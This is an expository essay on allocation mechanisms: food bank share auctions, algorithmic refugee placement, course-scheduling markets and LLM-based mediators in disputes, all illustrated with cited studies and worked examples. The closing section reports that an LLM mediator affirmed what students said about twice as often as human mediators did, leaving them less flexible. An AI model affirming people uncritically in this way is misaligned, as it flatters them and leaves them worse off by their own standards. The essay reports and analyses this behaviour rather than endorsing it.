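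A need formula still applies after the auction. *Multi-Period Donation Allocation for Food Banks under Stochastic Capacity and Supply* (2026) describes a large food bank in North Carolina that must document that it distributes donated food nearly equally. Under perfect equality, a county with 5 per cent of the region's food-insecure people would get 5 per cent of the food. The food bank at least knows what is in its warehouse, which Feeding America did not.

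The budgets can be unfair even if every food bank bids sensibly. *Targeting Without Transfers* (2026) notes that the share formula is an imperfect measure of need because local donors differ in generosity. In Prendergast's model, the food bank with generous donors ends up with as many staples as the others and more cereal. Feeding America could give fewer shares to food banks whose purchases suggest they have plenty. But food banks could then protect their budgets by buying food they didn't need, and the directors were firmly against letting past purchases affect future shares.

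Unfair budgets also make bids a poor guide to who would benefit most. Altmann estimates that an extra share is worth up to four times as much to some food banks as to others. To compare food banks in this way, he assumes that unexplained differences in how much a food bank values particular loads are equally large at every food bank. If he is right, a bid of 1,000 shares from one food bank can reflect as strong a need as a bid of 4,000 from another, but the higher bid will always win.

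The system was still running in November 2025, when a government shutdown disrupted programmes that supply baby formula. Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025) followed a Missouri food bank as it tried to win a truckload of formula. The truckload went to a New York food bank for 40,000 shares, more than the Missouri food bank had in its account. The New York food bank may have bid more because it needed the formula more or only because it had more shares.

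## Placing refugees by predicted employment and by their own choice

Refugees usually have less say over where they will live than American food banks have over what they receive. Swiss officials divide asylum cases among 26 cantons roughly by population, and consider a refugee's wishes only in narrow cases such as close family ties or health needs. In the United States, resettlement agencies have typically picked a family's city before the family arrives, based on which local offices have room and without interviewing the family. Since 2018, researchers have proposed placing people where they are most likely to find work, and several governments and agencies have tried it.

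### Predicting jobs, then assigning families

The method, called outcome-based matching, comes from Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues, in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (2018). They first fit a separate statistical model for each location, using data on whether earlier refugees there found work and on characteristics such as their age, sex, language and country of origin. Running a new arrival's details through every model gives a predicted chance of employment in each place. Using separate models means the predictions can reflect that a place suits some people better than others. In Switzerland, for example, speaking French helps African refugees more in French-speaking cantons than in German-speaking ones.

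Members of a family have to live in the same place, so the next step is to combine their predictions. Bansak and colleagues preferred to use the chance that at least one of them finds work. If two adults have chances p and q, this is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). Suppose a husband has a 70 per cent chance of a job in town X and 50 per cent in town Y, while his wife has 10 per cent in X and 40 per cent in Y. The chance that at least one of them works is 73 per cent in X and 70 per cent in Y, so the family goes to X. If the planner averages their chances instead, the result is 40 per cent in X and 45 per cent in Y, so the family goes to Y, where the wife is four times as likely to get a job as in X.

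Finally, a program assigns all the families at once to maximise the average, without sending any place more families than it can take.

To estimate the benefit, the researchers took refugees who already had placements, worked out where the algorithm would have sent them, and used the models to predict how many would have found work there. Predicted employment after 90 days rose from 34 to 48 per cent in the United States, and in the third year from 15 to 26 per cent in Switzerland.

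### Whether the gains were real

Such tests can show gains that don't exist. Suppose a refugee has a 30 per cent chance of finding work everywhere, but the models, which have limited data, give estimates between 20 and 40 per cent. The algorithm picks the place with the 40 per cent estimate, which looks like a gain of ten points. This error is called the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) describes a simulated refugee programme in which no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard method estimated that employment would rise by about 60 per cent.

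Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, re-estimated the American gains using methods that rely less on the models. One method counts only refugees whom officers happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them, and gives extra weight to those in places that officers rarely chose. On the original data, this method estimates a gain of 14 percentage points, close to the 13 that the models predicted, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from just below zero to 29. On data for the whole of 2016, it estimates 4 points, and the interval again includes zero. Methods that combine the models with observed outcomes give 8 or 9 points on the same data. The American gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

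The best evidence comes from Switzerland, where the migration authority tested an early version of GeoMatch, a tool based on the 2018 method. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, followed 2,000 cases, each a family or a single person, placed between January 2020 and June 2023. A computer randomly decided whether the placement officer saw the canton GeoMatch recommended or one drawn by lot. Neither the officers nor the refugees knew which kind of recommendation it was. The two sets of cases had the same number of places in each canton for each group of nationalities, so GeoMatch couldn't raise employment just by sending more people to cantons with more jobs.

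| Outcome | With a canton drawn by lot | Change with GeoMatch (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of months in work over three years | 22.3% | +2.2 |
| The same, for cases placed in 2022–2023 | 22.3% | +3.9 |
| An adult in work after 36 months | 47.7% | +5.2 |
| An adult who held one job for at least six months | 40.2% | +5.6 |

For individual refugees, employment after 36 months rose by 4.6 points, less than half the 11 that the 2018 paper predicted. But the trial and the 2018 test involved different populations and rules. The 2018 test had no nationality quotas, used more information about each person, and placed a whole year's arrivals at once, whereas the trial had to place cases as they came in. The pandemic also made the older employment records a poor guide, and GeoMatch had no detectable effect on people placed in 2020 or 2021.

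Officers could reject any recommendation, but they accepted about 97 per cent of them, including those drawn by lot. They couldn't tell these from the algorithm's recommendations and had little information of their own, so their approval was a weak check on the algorithm.

The trial shows that placing refugees by predicted employment led to higher employment than placing them by lottery. It doesn't compare predictions with what refugees would have chosen, because nobody in either group had a choice. The researchers also didn't measure whether people were happy with where they ended up. Few moved to another canton, but Swiss law restricts such moves.

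### Asking people what they want from a place

In Germany, two universities and four federal states developed Match'In from 2021 to 2025. It identifies what an asylum seeker needs and looks for a municipality that can provide it. More than 20 municipalities tried it with adults travelling alone. According to Match'In (2026), the algorithm uses refugees' health needs, education, work experience and family relations, along with preferences such as hobbies or a wish to live close to nature. The municipalities supply information about themselves, and the algorithm proposes how to distribute the refugees among them.

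Asking refugees how they want to live avoids a problem with asking them to rank towns. Someone who has just arrived may never have heard of Hildesheim, but she knows that she needs dialysis and wants to keep playing football. The mediator then works out where she could live that way. It can still get this wrong, for example by treating football as a minor hobby when it is how she makes friends.

The University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, which helped to develop the system, reports in *“Match’In” Pilot Project* (2025) that different municipalities suit different people, and that the system's placements fit better than largely random ones. A better fit between a person's answers and a town's facilities is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial of how people fared. The project is now extending the procedure to families and developing an app for refugees to enter their own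 details.

A smaller German programme, Re:Match (2025), used people's preferences and profiles to move 78 displaced Ukrainians from Poland to six municipalities in 2023. By the end of its second phase it had moved 137 people, according to Governance Platform's *Re:MatchJob*.

### Free choice above a minimum

A government may be willing to let refugees choose where they live as long as enough of them find work. Acharya, Bansak and Hainmueller (2019), in *Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching*, designed a procedure for this, the constrained priority mechanism. The planner sets the lowest average chance of employment it will accept. Families rank the places they care about and take turns in random order. Each family gets the highest place on its list that has room and still lets the planner assign the remaining families without the average falling below the minimum. A family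 that can't have any place it ranked waits until the end, when the planner assigns all such families to maximise employment.

Suppose three families need homes and three towns, A, B and C, have room for one family each. The table shows each family's chance of employment in each town and, in brackets, how the family ranks that town.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family 1 | 0.6 (2nd) | 0.5 (3rd) | 0.2 (1st) |
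| Family 2 | 0.5 (2nd) | 0.3 (1st) | 0.4 (3rd) |
| Family 3 | 0.3 (1st) | 0.2 (3rd) | 0.3 (2nd) |

Suppose the planner sets a floor of 0.40. Family 1 goes first and asks for C. With Family 1 in C, the highest possible average is 0.30, reached by sending Family 2 to A and Family 3 to B. That is below the floor, so the planner considers Family 1's second choice, A. With Family 1 in A, the average can reach 0.40, so Family 1 gets A. Family 2 then gets B, its first choice, and Family 3 gets C.

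| Rule | Family 1 | Family 2 | Family 3 | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | C (1st) | B (1st) | A (1st) | 0.267 |
| Highest employment | B (3rd) | A (2nd) | C (2nd) | 0.433 |
| Floor of 0.40 | A (2nd) | B (1st) | C (2nd) | 0.400 |

Compared with maximising employment, the floor gives Families 1 and 2 towns they like better and keeps Family 3 in the same town, but the expected number of families in work falls from 1.3 to 1.2.

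The mechanism is strategy-proof because the towns open to a family depend on the predictions, the floor and the families that went before, not on the family's own ranking. The ranking only determines which open town the family gets, so it should list its true favourites in order. However, a family that leaves some towns unranked because it knows nothing about them might have done better by ranking them if it does prefer some to others. A family can also still gain by distorting the information behind the predictions. If Family 1 could raise its predicted chance in C to 0.6, perhaps by overstating how well it speaks the local language, giving everyone their first choice would meet the floor and Family 1 would get C.

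The result is also constrained efficient, meaning that any other assignment that meets the floor and gives one family a town it prefers also gives another family a town it likes less. Several assignments can pass this test, and the order of turns affects which one the families get. If Family 3 goes first, it takes A, and the other two each get their third choice.

Acharya and colleagues suggest letting families choose first if their chance of work hardly depends on where they live, since their choices do little to lower the average. In their simulations, this usually gave more families one of their top three places. It would backfire here because Family 3's chance of work depends least on where it lives.

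They also tried the mechanism on 561 families who came to the United States in 2016. Nobody had asked these families where they wanted to live, so the researchers assumed that a family preferred the cities it was least likely to leave.

| | Predicted employment | Families placed in a top-three city |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest floors | 41% | 25% |
| Highest possible floor | 52% | 15% |

Even with the lowest floors, only a quarter of families got a top-three city, because many wanted the same ones. Most of the rise in employment, from an actual 34 per cent to a predicted 41, came from the planner's predictions rather than the families' choices. Each family ranked only ten cities, and the planner used predicted employment to place those who got none of the ten. When families ranked every city, predicted employment was 36 per cent.

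### Who the floor is for

In the illustration, the floor puts Family 1 in town A and Family 3 in town C, though each would prefer the other's town. The planner has to refuse a swap because the average chance of work would fall to 0.267. The whole fall comes from Family 1, whose chance would drop from 0.6 to 0.2, since Family 3's chance is 0.3 in either town.

If the planner refuses the swap because Family 1 would be better off with a job, it is overriding the family's preference for the family's own good. If it refuses because it would have to support Family 1 without one, it is protecting taxpayers, which isn't paternalism. Family 1 could still object that the saving is too small to justify keeping it out of the town it wants. The mechanism works the same way in both cases, so a government can adopt it without saying which reason it has.

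The rule that maximises employment creates a different conflict, between the two families, even if employment is all they care about. It sends Family 1 to B, where its chance of employment is 0.5, so that Family 2 can have A. Compared with the floor, Family 1's chance is 0.1 lower and Family 2's is 0.2 higher.

Critics suspect that governments like outcome-based matching mainly because it saves them money. The savings are large. In the Swiss trial, Bansak and colleagues estimate that each extra month of work is worth 1,950 Swiss francs to the state, including 1,500 francs in federal support it no longer pays. Running the tool costs about 50 francs per adult and brings in about 1,300 francs net over three years. Bansak and colleagues leave out what refugees gain, so we can't tell from their figures how refugees and the state share the benefit. An employed refugee earned an average of 2,932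 francs a month before deductions, but the loss of public support offsets part of this.

A government that pays people's living costs has a legitimate interest in whether they work. It can also increase employment without overriding anyone's choice of town. *Policies for Refugee Integration* (Hainmueller, 2026) reviews 181 publications and finds that bans on working can reduce refugees' employment for years after the bans end. It concludes that the available evidence on costs favours lifting such restrictions as well as improving placement. A state that forbids refugees to work therefore has a weak case for overruling their choice of town to improve their employment.

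### What employment leaves out

Outcome-based matching uses employment as a proxy for welfare. In Sen's terms, employment is the informational basis of the placement. The Swiss measure counts a doctor who washes dishes for three years as a complete success and one who spends those years studying to requalify as a complete failure. It also leaves out whether people feel safe, have relatives nearby or can get treatment for trauma.

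One reply is that work is a reasonable proxy because it brings income and independence, and early jobs tend to lead to later ones. In the older Swiss data, refugees who had work at the end of their first year were 43 percentage points more likely to have it at the end of their third. The trial also increased the number of people in lasting jobs. These are good reasons to care about employment, but they don't show that a particular family would be better off having a somewhat higher chance of work than living near its relatives.

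Another reply is that the method can maximise any measurable outcome. Bansak and colleagues suggested that planners could use a weighted average of predicted success and refugees' preferences, if they had data on both. Someone would have to choose the weights, and families would have a reason to exaggerate their preference for their favourite town. Planners also need years of records for any outcome they want to predict, and governments record employment much more reliably than loneliness.

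### Learning from past placements

The Dutch reception agency, COA, began piloting GeoMatch in 2021 to help place refugees among 35 labour market regions. In *GeoMatch/MisMatch* (2026), Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues examined 35 documents released under freedom of information law. They argue that the system puts the overall outcome ahead of individual refugees' opportunities, risks discriminating by ethnicity, sex and marital status, and makes decisions that refugees and staff can't easily contest.

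The system learns from what happened to earlier refugees, including any discrimination they met. If employers in one region rarely hired Somalis, the model will predict poor chances there for the next Somali applicant. Sending him elsewhere may help him, but those employers will then see fewer Somali applicants. Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country* quotes a warning in one of the documents of a "high risk of discrimination" because some variables relate to ethnicity. The researchers add that nationality affects the predictions while education and work experience count for little. Better data on skills might reduce this problem, as the Swiss system had no data on education or work experience.

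Alajak also objects that the algorithm gives a region to whoever has even a slightly higher chance of success there, so people with poor prospects end up in poor regions. This isn't quite accurate, because the algorithm maximises the total. In the illustration, Family 2 gets A although Family 1 has a better chance there, because Family 1 has a good alternative. But the worry is still justified. Suppose one refugee has a 60 per cent chance of work in a strong region and 40 in a weak one, while another has 10 and 5. The algorithm halves the second refugee's chance of a job by sending them to the weak region, because that lowers the total by 5 percentage points, whereas sending the first refugee there would lower it by 20.

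In reply to this kind of worry, Bansak and colleagues argue that a refugee who didn't know their own circumstances would have reason to prefer the algorithm to the lottery, because the whole range of outcomes improved. Among people placed in 2022 and 2023, 34.4 per cent of GeoMatch cases had no work in three years, compared with 39.0 per cent of the others. They acknowledge that such figures can't show whether particular people lost out. Alajak and colleagues can't show this either, because their documents describe how the Dutch system works, not what happened to the people it placed.

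### When refugees don't know the places

Refugees may choose badly because they know little about their options. In the American data, the cities families seemed to prefer were almost uncorrelated with those where they were likely to find work quickly (0.03 on average). This is weak evidence of ignorance, since the researchers inferred preferences from who moved away. Earlier research found that refugees who move are often looking for work, so these families may have been looking for better jobs than those available in their first 90 days.

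Families also know things that the records leave out, such as a cousin's offer of work in a restaurant. Acharya and colleagues therefore suggest telling families their predicted chances of work before they rank the places. If families then choose places where their predicted chances are higher, the floor will block fewer of their choices. If a family learns that its predicted chance of work is 20 per cent in one town and 60 per cent in another, and still prefers the first, a planner can no longer say that the family chose it without knowing those figures.

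Predictions can also help people who are free to choose where they live. In Canada, according to Alajak and colleagues, GeoMatch was meant to steer newcomers away from automatically preferring big cities by predicting how they would do in less familiar places. Newcomers could ignore this advice.

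## University courses and students who misstate what they want

Refugees may choose a town badly because they know little about it. MBA students at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, usually know much more about their courses, and the school doesn't claim to know better than they do what they should take. But some can still end up with schedules they don't want because of how they filled in a form. A mediator that follows a form that misstates a student's wishes serves neither her wishes nor her interests.

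### How Course Match turns scores into schedules

Wharton used to give students points to bid for courses. Like the food banks' shares, the points had no value outside the system. But students couldn't save them indefinitely, so someone who narrowly lost a bid might graduate with many points they could no longer use. In autumn 2013 the school switched to a system called Course Match. The economist Eric Budish had proposed the underlying method in 2011, and *Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) describes the version that Wharton uses.

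A student scores each course from 0 to 100. She can also add or subtract points for a pair of courses. For example, if she wants either of two accounting courses but not both, she can subtract enough from the pair to make the second one worthless. The value of a schedule is the sum of its scores and adjustments. She has only these few numbers to express how she ranks what may be hundreds of millions of possible schedules.

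Every student then gets almost the same budget of artificial money. The computer looks for prices at which demand for each course roughly matches the number of seats, and gives each student the schedule she values most among those she can afford. Economists call this an approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. The budgets can't be exactly equal. If two students with 5,000 points each want the last seat in a course above all else, both can afford it at a price of 5,000 and neither can at 5,001. If one of them has 5,001 points, only she can afford it at the higher price. If any course still has too many students, the computer raises its price. It then increases everyone's budget by a fixed percentage and lets students take turns claiming empty seats.

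In a large school, one student's scores hardly affect the prices, so she has little to gain by misstating them. She may still do so by accident. Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation*, give an example with four courses and a student who can take two. With her budget rescaled to 100 points, it looks like this:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
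| Price | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| What the course is worth to her | 85 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| The score she gives it | 75 | 77 | 42 | 45 |

She can't afford A and B together. B and D score highest among the schedules within her budget, at 122, so she gets those. They are worth only 110 to her, whereas A and C would have been worth 135. None of her scores is off by more than ten, yet she gets the worst of the four pairs that combine an expensive course with a cheap one.

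### Testing the scores against direct choices

*Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* (Budish and Kessler, 2016) tested the method on 132 Wharton MBA students before the school adopted it. The students used both the old auction and the new method to build a schedule of five courses from a list of 25 real ones. They had ten minutes to enter their scores. They then chose the schedule they preferred from each of up to 19 pairs. Budish and Kessler treated these direct choices as the students' true preferences, since choosing between two schedules is much easier than scoring 25 courses.

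The scores contradicted the direct choices in 15.6 per cent of comparisons, and three-quarters of students had at least one contradiction. When students said they strongly preferred one schedule, the rate fell to 7.9 per cent. Some of the contradictions may come from errors in the direct choices rather than in the scores. Students who had received different schedules from the two systems compared them at the start and again at the end, and 17 out of 115 changed their answer. They could not say that they were indifferent, and no real seats were at stake.

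Students had most trouble saying how much they liked each course. Suppose one schedule contains a student's first, third, fifth, seventh and ninth favourite courses, and another contains her second, fourth, sixth, eighth and tenth. The order of her scores alone shows that she prefers the first. But if one schedule has her top two courses and three she likes much less, and the other has five from the middle of her list, her preference depends on the size of the scores. Contradictions were 21 percentage points more common in comparisons of the second kind.

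The form also caused some of the contradictions. Some students want a class on every day from Monday to Thursday, or no long gaps between classes, and they had no way to say so on the form. Contradictions were about six points more common when the schedule with the lower score had one of these features and the other didn't, although this result is only marginally significant. Students could have expressed some other wishes through the adjustments for pairs, but at least half made none.

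The mistakes cost the new system much of its advantage over the auction:

| Number of students who | According to their scores | According to their direct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred their schedule from the new system | 79 | 56 |
| Preferred their schedule from the auction | 35 | 42 |
| Envied fewer classmates under the new system | 35 | 40 |
| Envied fewer classmates under the auction | 4 | 23 |

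The new system still did better, but chance alone would produce a lead as large as 56 to 42 about one time in ten. The result for envy is stronger. The scores make the new system look better than it is partly because it picks the schedule with the highest score, which favours courses the student has scored too highly. This is the winner's curse again, as with the refugees' predicted chances of work, and it will lead any mediator to overestimate its results if it judges them by the same statements it used to produce them.

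Wharton responded by training students to think about the strength of their preferences. It also expanded a tool that lists the schedules that rank highest under a student's scores, so that she can change the scores if the order looks wrong. The share of students satisfied with their schedules rose from 45 per cent in the auction's last year to 64 per cent in the first year of Course Match, and the share who thought the system allocated classes fairly rose from 28 to 65 per cent. Other things may have changed between the two surveys, and Budish later acquired a stake in the company that Wharton set up to own the software. But the main evidence of how often students' scores are wrong comes from his own experiment.

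### Applicants who rank the unfunded place first

Researchers in the Wharton experiment needed a second set of answers to find the mistakes, but in Israel's match for graduate psychology programmes, some mistakes are visible in the applicants' own rankings. In *Redesigning the Israeli Psychology Master's Match*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer (2017) describe how they designed the match to be strategy-proof for applicants. *Strategic Behavior in a Strategy Proof Environment* explains that some programmes have both funded and unfunded places, which applicants can rank separately.

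The match uses a version of a procedure called deferred acceptance. Each applicant first applies for her first choice. Programmes provisionally keep the applicants they like best and reject the others, who then apply for the next place on their lists. No place is final until the applications stop, so an applicant loses nothing by trying for a funded place first. If the programme rejects her for that place, it considers her for an unfunded one just as it would have if she had ranked the unfunded place first.

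Yet in *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures* (2020), the same three economists report that applicants often said they would rather not receive funding. A post on a market-design blog, *Incentive compatibility is not enough* (2020), suggests that these applicants may have been confused. Some may have feared that asking for money would hurt their chances, as it might in an ordinary application.

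A strategy-proof rule removes the reason to misstate a preference, but people also have to understand and trust it. The organisers could move the funded place up automatically, and would usually be right. But funding might come with conditions that an applicant wants to avoid, so it would be better to ask her whether she meant the unusual ranking.

### Choosing the next question

Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues designed a system that looks for such mistakes when the form shows no sign of them. It first fits a model of the student's preferences to her scores. Using provisional prices, it finds the affordable schedule that the model predicts she will like best and has her compare it with another. It then updates the model with her answer and picks the next comparison.

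In the example with four courses, the system first asks the student to compare B and D with A and D. She prefers A and D, so it raises its estimate for A from 75 to 80 and lowers its estimate for B from 77 to 72. It then asks about A and C, which she prefers to A and D, and it adjusts its estimates for C and D in the same way. After two answers, the system has found her best schedule.

The system uses later questions to place each new schedule in a list already ordered by the student's earlier answers. It starts near the middle of the list, and each answer rules out about half of the remaining positions. After 25 answers it can rank at least ten schedules, which settles all 45 comparisons between them.

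The researchers tested this on simulated students who made mistakes about as often as those in Budish and Kessler's experiment. In the table, 100 is what the average student would get if the system knew everyone's preferences perfectly.

| Information the system has | Average student | Worst-off student |
|---|---|---|
| Scores with mistakes | 79.3 | 41.5 |
| The same, plus 10 random comparisons | 79.9 | 42.2 |
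| The same, plus 10 chosen comparisons | 87.6 | 52.2 |
| The same, plus 20 chosen comparisons | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| Scores without mistakes | 98.8 | 72.7 |

The average student loses 19.5 points to mistakes. Ten well-chosen questions recover 8.3 of them, and twenty recover more than half. By comparison, Course Match without any questions is only 2.8 points better than letting students pick schedules in random order. Random questions are nearly useless because the model soon predicts more than 90 per cent of the answers correctly. It learns more from the questions it chooses, because it predicts only 50 to 60 per cent of those answers correctly.

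These results weaken the case for overriding people. Suppose a tutor looks at the scores in the example and thinks the student would be happier with A and C. If he changed her schedule himself, he would be overriding what she said for her own good. Asking her two questions instead leads to the same schedule, but she chooses it herself, and he would learn from her answers if he were wrong about her. Much of what looks like a conflict between what people say they want and what is good for them may come from people misstating what they want, which a mediator can correct without deciding what is good for anyone.

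Asking questions can't resolve every conflict. If Ben understands what late shifts will do to him and still wants the overtime, more comparisons will only confirm that. A student may also have lowered her hopes to fit her circumstances, and her answers may reflect that as much as her scores did.

The simulation may also be too optimistic. In the main results, the simulated students make no mistakes in their comparisons, although the researchers report that the gains remain large when many answers are wrong. No school had tried the system when the researchers wrote. Even in the simulation, a student who answered ten questions when nobody else did was worse off about one time in ten.

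### Letting a language model answer

A student could also describe what she wants in a paragraph and let a language model make the comparisons. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that this made students' schedules 19.3 per cent more valuable, compared with 14.2 per cent when students answered 20 comparisons themselves. But the students were simulated, and another language model wrote their descriptions from a complete numerical record of their preferences, which no real student has. The simulation also gave every course unlimited seats.

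Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, tried a similar method on 781 real people who do paid online tasks. Each person described the tasks they liked and then ranked 50 of them, starting from a random order. Fully sorting 50 tasks takes about 39 moves, but the submitted lists were only about 19 moves from the starting order. Most people had moved their favourites to the top and left much of the rest alone. MBA students did the same with a list of 31 projects, even though their rankings determined which project they would spend the semester on, so higher stakes don't seem to solve the problem.

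A language model turned each description into numerical values, which the researchers used to assign tasks in a simulated market. Two days later, 704 of the participants chose between the task from the market and two others, without knowing how the researchers had picked any of them. The researchers picked one of the others by having people take turns according to their own rankings, and the other through a game in which each person applied for a single task. Participants tended to prefer the market's task and the turn-taking task to the game's when many people wanted the same tasks, but tended to prefer the game's when few did. This suggests that the descriptions contained useful information, but not that they were better than the rankings, because the researchers also allocated tasks differently for each.

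In the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang, a model predicted a person's new choices as accurately from two past choices as from the person's written instructions. A language model can also ask its own questions. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025) describes models that question auction bidders in ordinary language and need about a fifth as many questions as older methods.

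When the language model answers the comparisons, though, it is predicting what the student would say, and she needs some way to find out when it is wrong. The model could answer the easy comparisons and leave the close ones to her.

### How questions can mislead

Answering questions takes effort, and each answer tends to help less than the last. In the simulation, the second ten comparisons add only 2.6 points. Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues suggest encouraging students to answer more questions by showing each student how much she can expect to gain from the next answer. This figure could also help her decide when to stop.

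The model also selects the questions. They cover schedules it predicts the student will like, so they may never include a course that she wrongly scored at zero. In the Wharton experiment, students gave a positive score to only half the courses. In the simulation, students leave out the courses they like least, but a real student might leave one out because she hasn't read the description.

People may also check a result less carefully after answering questions about what they want. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which an AI assistant recommended plans to 180 people for everyday decisions such as buying a door lock. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Two of the three plans each person saw broke a stated requirement, for instance by delivering a lock in two weeks when it had to be in place within one.

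| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty plan unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions accepted 60 per cent of faulty plans when the fault was in a part they had been asked about, and 43 per cent when it was elsewhere. The plans always followed the preferences they had just given, so they may have assumed the rest was right too.

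This matters for course allocation because the system that Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues propose assigns schedules using the model's estimates, including for schedules the student never compared. They considered having the model suggest new scores for her to accept or reject, but thought this would be too much work. Instead, they let her drop the model and go back to her original scores. They also propose surveying students by showing each one her schedule next to the one she would have got without the model, and asking which she prefers. If the school asked before the schedules were final, she could still object.

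## AI mediators tested in disputes and group discussions

A mediator in a dispute has to work out what two people want when they may be accusing each other of lying and either may have reasons to hide what they want. Researchers have tested language models in this role, often against human mediators. To measure success, some count agreements, some score the outcome against each side's stated priorities, and some ask people whether they approve.

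### An argument about a basketball jersey

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) asked 164 people in the United States to play an online seller with an unhappy customer. The buyer thinks the seller sent the wrong basketball jersey, the seller thinks the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. They must settle the refund, the two reviews and the apologies. Before the argument, each seller divided 100 points among these issues by importance, and could earn up to $3 extra for a deal that matched their priorities. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, always played the buyer and put 57 of its points on the refund.

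Some sellers had a human mediator, some had an AI mediator and the rest had none. The human mediators were online workers, not trained professionals. The AI mediator used two OpenAI models. After every message, GPT-5 mini rated the need to step in, and GPT-5 wrote something whenever the rating went above seven out of ten. Human and AI mediators had much the same instructions, and both could see how the two sides had divided their points.

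Mediation didn't clearly help people reach a deal. One side walked away in 47 per cent of disputes with an AI mediator, 54 per cent with no mediator and 58 per cent with a human one. These differences could easily be due to chance.

The AI mediator had an advantage over the human ones when the two sides cared most about different issues. Suppose a seller puts 70 points on getting the buyer's review taken down and 10 on avoiding a refund, while the buyer puts 57 on getting the refund and 14 on keeping the review. If the seller pays the refund and the buyer removes the review, they score a total of 127 points, compared with 80 if the seller wins on both issues and 71 if the buyer does. If the seller put the same number of points on each issue as the buyer, every settlement would total 71, so they couldn't raise the total by trading one issue for the other.

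The more room there was for such trades, the better the AI mediator did relative to the human ones. This pattern was statistically significant for the sellers' points, just missed significance for the two sides' combined points, and wasn't significant for the buyers' points alone. Hale and Gratch compared points only between disputes with an AI mediator and disputes with a human one, so we don't know whether the sellers would have scored just as well without any mediator.

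The most likely explanation for the higher scores is that the AI suggested trades more often. It did so after 38 per cent of the messages it could have responded to, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. One AI message offered the parties a choice of two complete packages, including a full refund for the returned jersey with neutral updates to both reviews. One human mediator just told the parties that both sides would have to compromise. But Hale and Gratch didn't test whether the suggestions caused the higher scores, and trained mediators might have suggested more trades.

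Sellers also wrote less angrily after the AI intervened. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18, while human mediators had no significant effect. Another language model scored the emotions, and its scores matched human ratings moderately well for anger but hardly at all for fear or sadness. A calmer seller isn't necessarily better off, since someone with good reason to be angry might then settle for too little.

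Outside observers liked the AI's messages too. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 106 people a dispute about the same jersey, with one intervention by GPT-4 and one by an untrained person. Without knowing which was which, 71 people preferred the AI's intervention and 35 preferred the human's. These observers had no stake in the dispute, so they were judging what sounded helpful.

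### Priorities that change during the argument

The points are based on what sellers said they wanted before the argument started. When sellers restated their priorities afterwards, the average rank correlation with their first answers was only 0.58. With four issues, swapping the top two priorities and swapping the bottom two gives a correlation of 0.6. A deal that scored well on the first list could therefore miss what the seller cared about most by the end.

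Some of this change may be noise, since people were playing a role and had no real jersey to sell. But sellers may also have learned what mattered to them during the dispute. A seller who began by thinking about the money might find, after the buyer calls him a cheat, that the review matters more. The economists Gottardi and Mezzetti, in *Shuttle diplomacy*, model a mediator who allows for this. She goes back and forth between private meetings with each party, proposing terms and helping each gradually discover what a settlement is worth to them. An AI mediator could do something similar by asking people for their priorities again before it suggests a deal.

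### Preparing people before they meet

Many mediators skip private conversations with the parties before the first joint session because they lack the time or the money. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a survey of over 1,000 mediators in which 34 per cent skipped substantive conversations of this kind in civil cases and 61 per cent in family cases. Bergen and Kraus built a system to hold these conversations, and its four main modules all use GPT-4o. One estimates the person's priorities, mood and willingness to cooperate. Another uses those estimates to decide what to ask next. A third checks each message before the person sees it, and a fourth writes a summary for the human mediator.

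Bergen and Kraus tested the system on students who imagined sharing a home with two people who wanted different rules about chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty students talked to the system for eight to ten minutes, and 18 talked to professional mediators. Afterwards, both groups trusted the mediator more and were more confident that the outcome would be good for everyone. The system inferred what students wanted more accurately, with a root mean squared error of 0.61 against 0.95 for the human mediators. The human mediators had to run the conversation and form their estimates at the same time, whereas the system has a module used only for estimating.

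The system had no information about what the other two housemates wanted. It could help a student work out what she might give up, but not whether anyone would offer her something in return. The human mediator has to find the trades later by comparing the summaries.

### Why too much agreement fails the party

In this first study, 36.6 per cent of the system's messages affirmed what the student had said, compared with 18.9 per cent of the human mediators' messages. On a five-point scale, students rated the three issues an average of 0.20 points more important than before after talking to the system, and 0.36 points less important after talking to a human mediator. Bergen and Kraus take this as a sign that the system made students less flexible.

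A mediator that affirms what people say can leave them worse off by their own standards, even if it seems to be respecting their stated preferences. Suppose a student negotiating with her housemates cares a lot about quiet before exams and a little about having friends over. If the mediator tells her that both demands are reasonable, she may insist on both and lose a deal that would have given her quiet in exchange for fewer guests. The mediator would help her more by asking which demand she would drop and what she would do if her housemates refused. It would also get a more accurate record of what she wants, because praising a vague answer doesn't clarify it.

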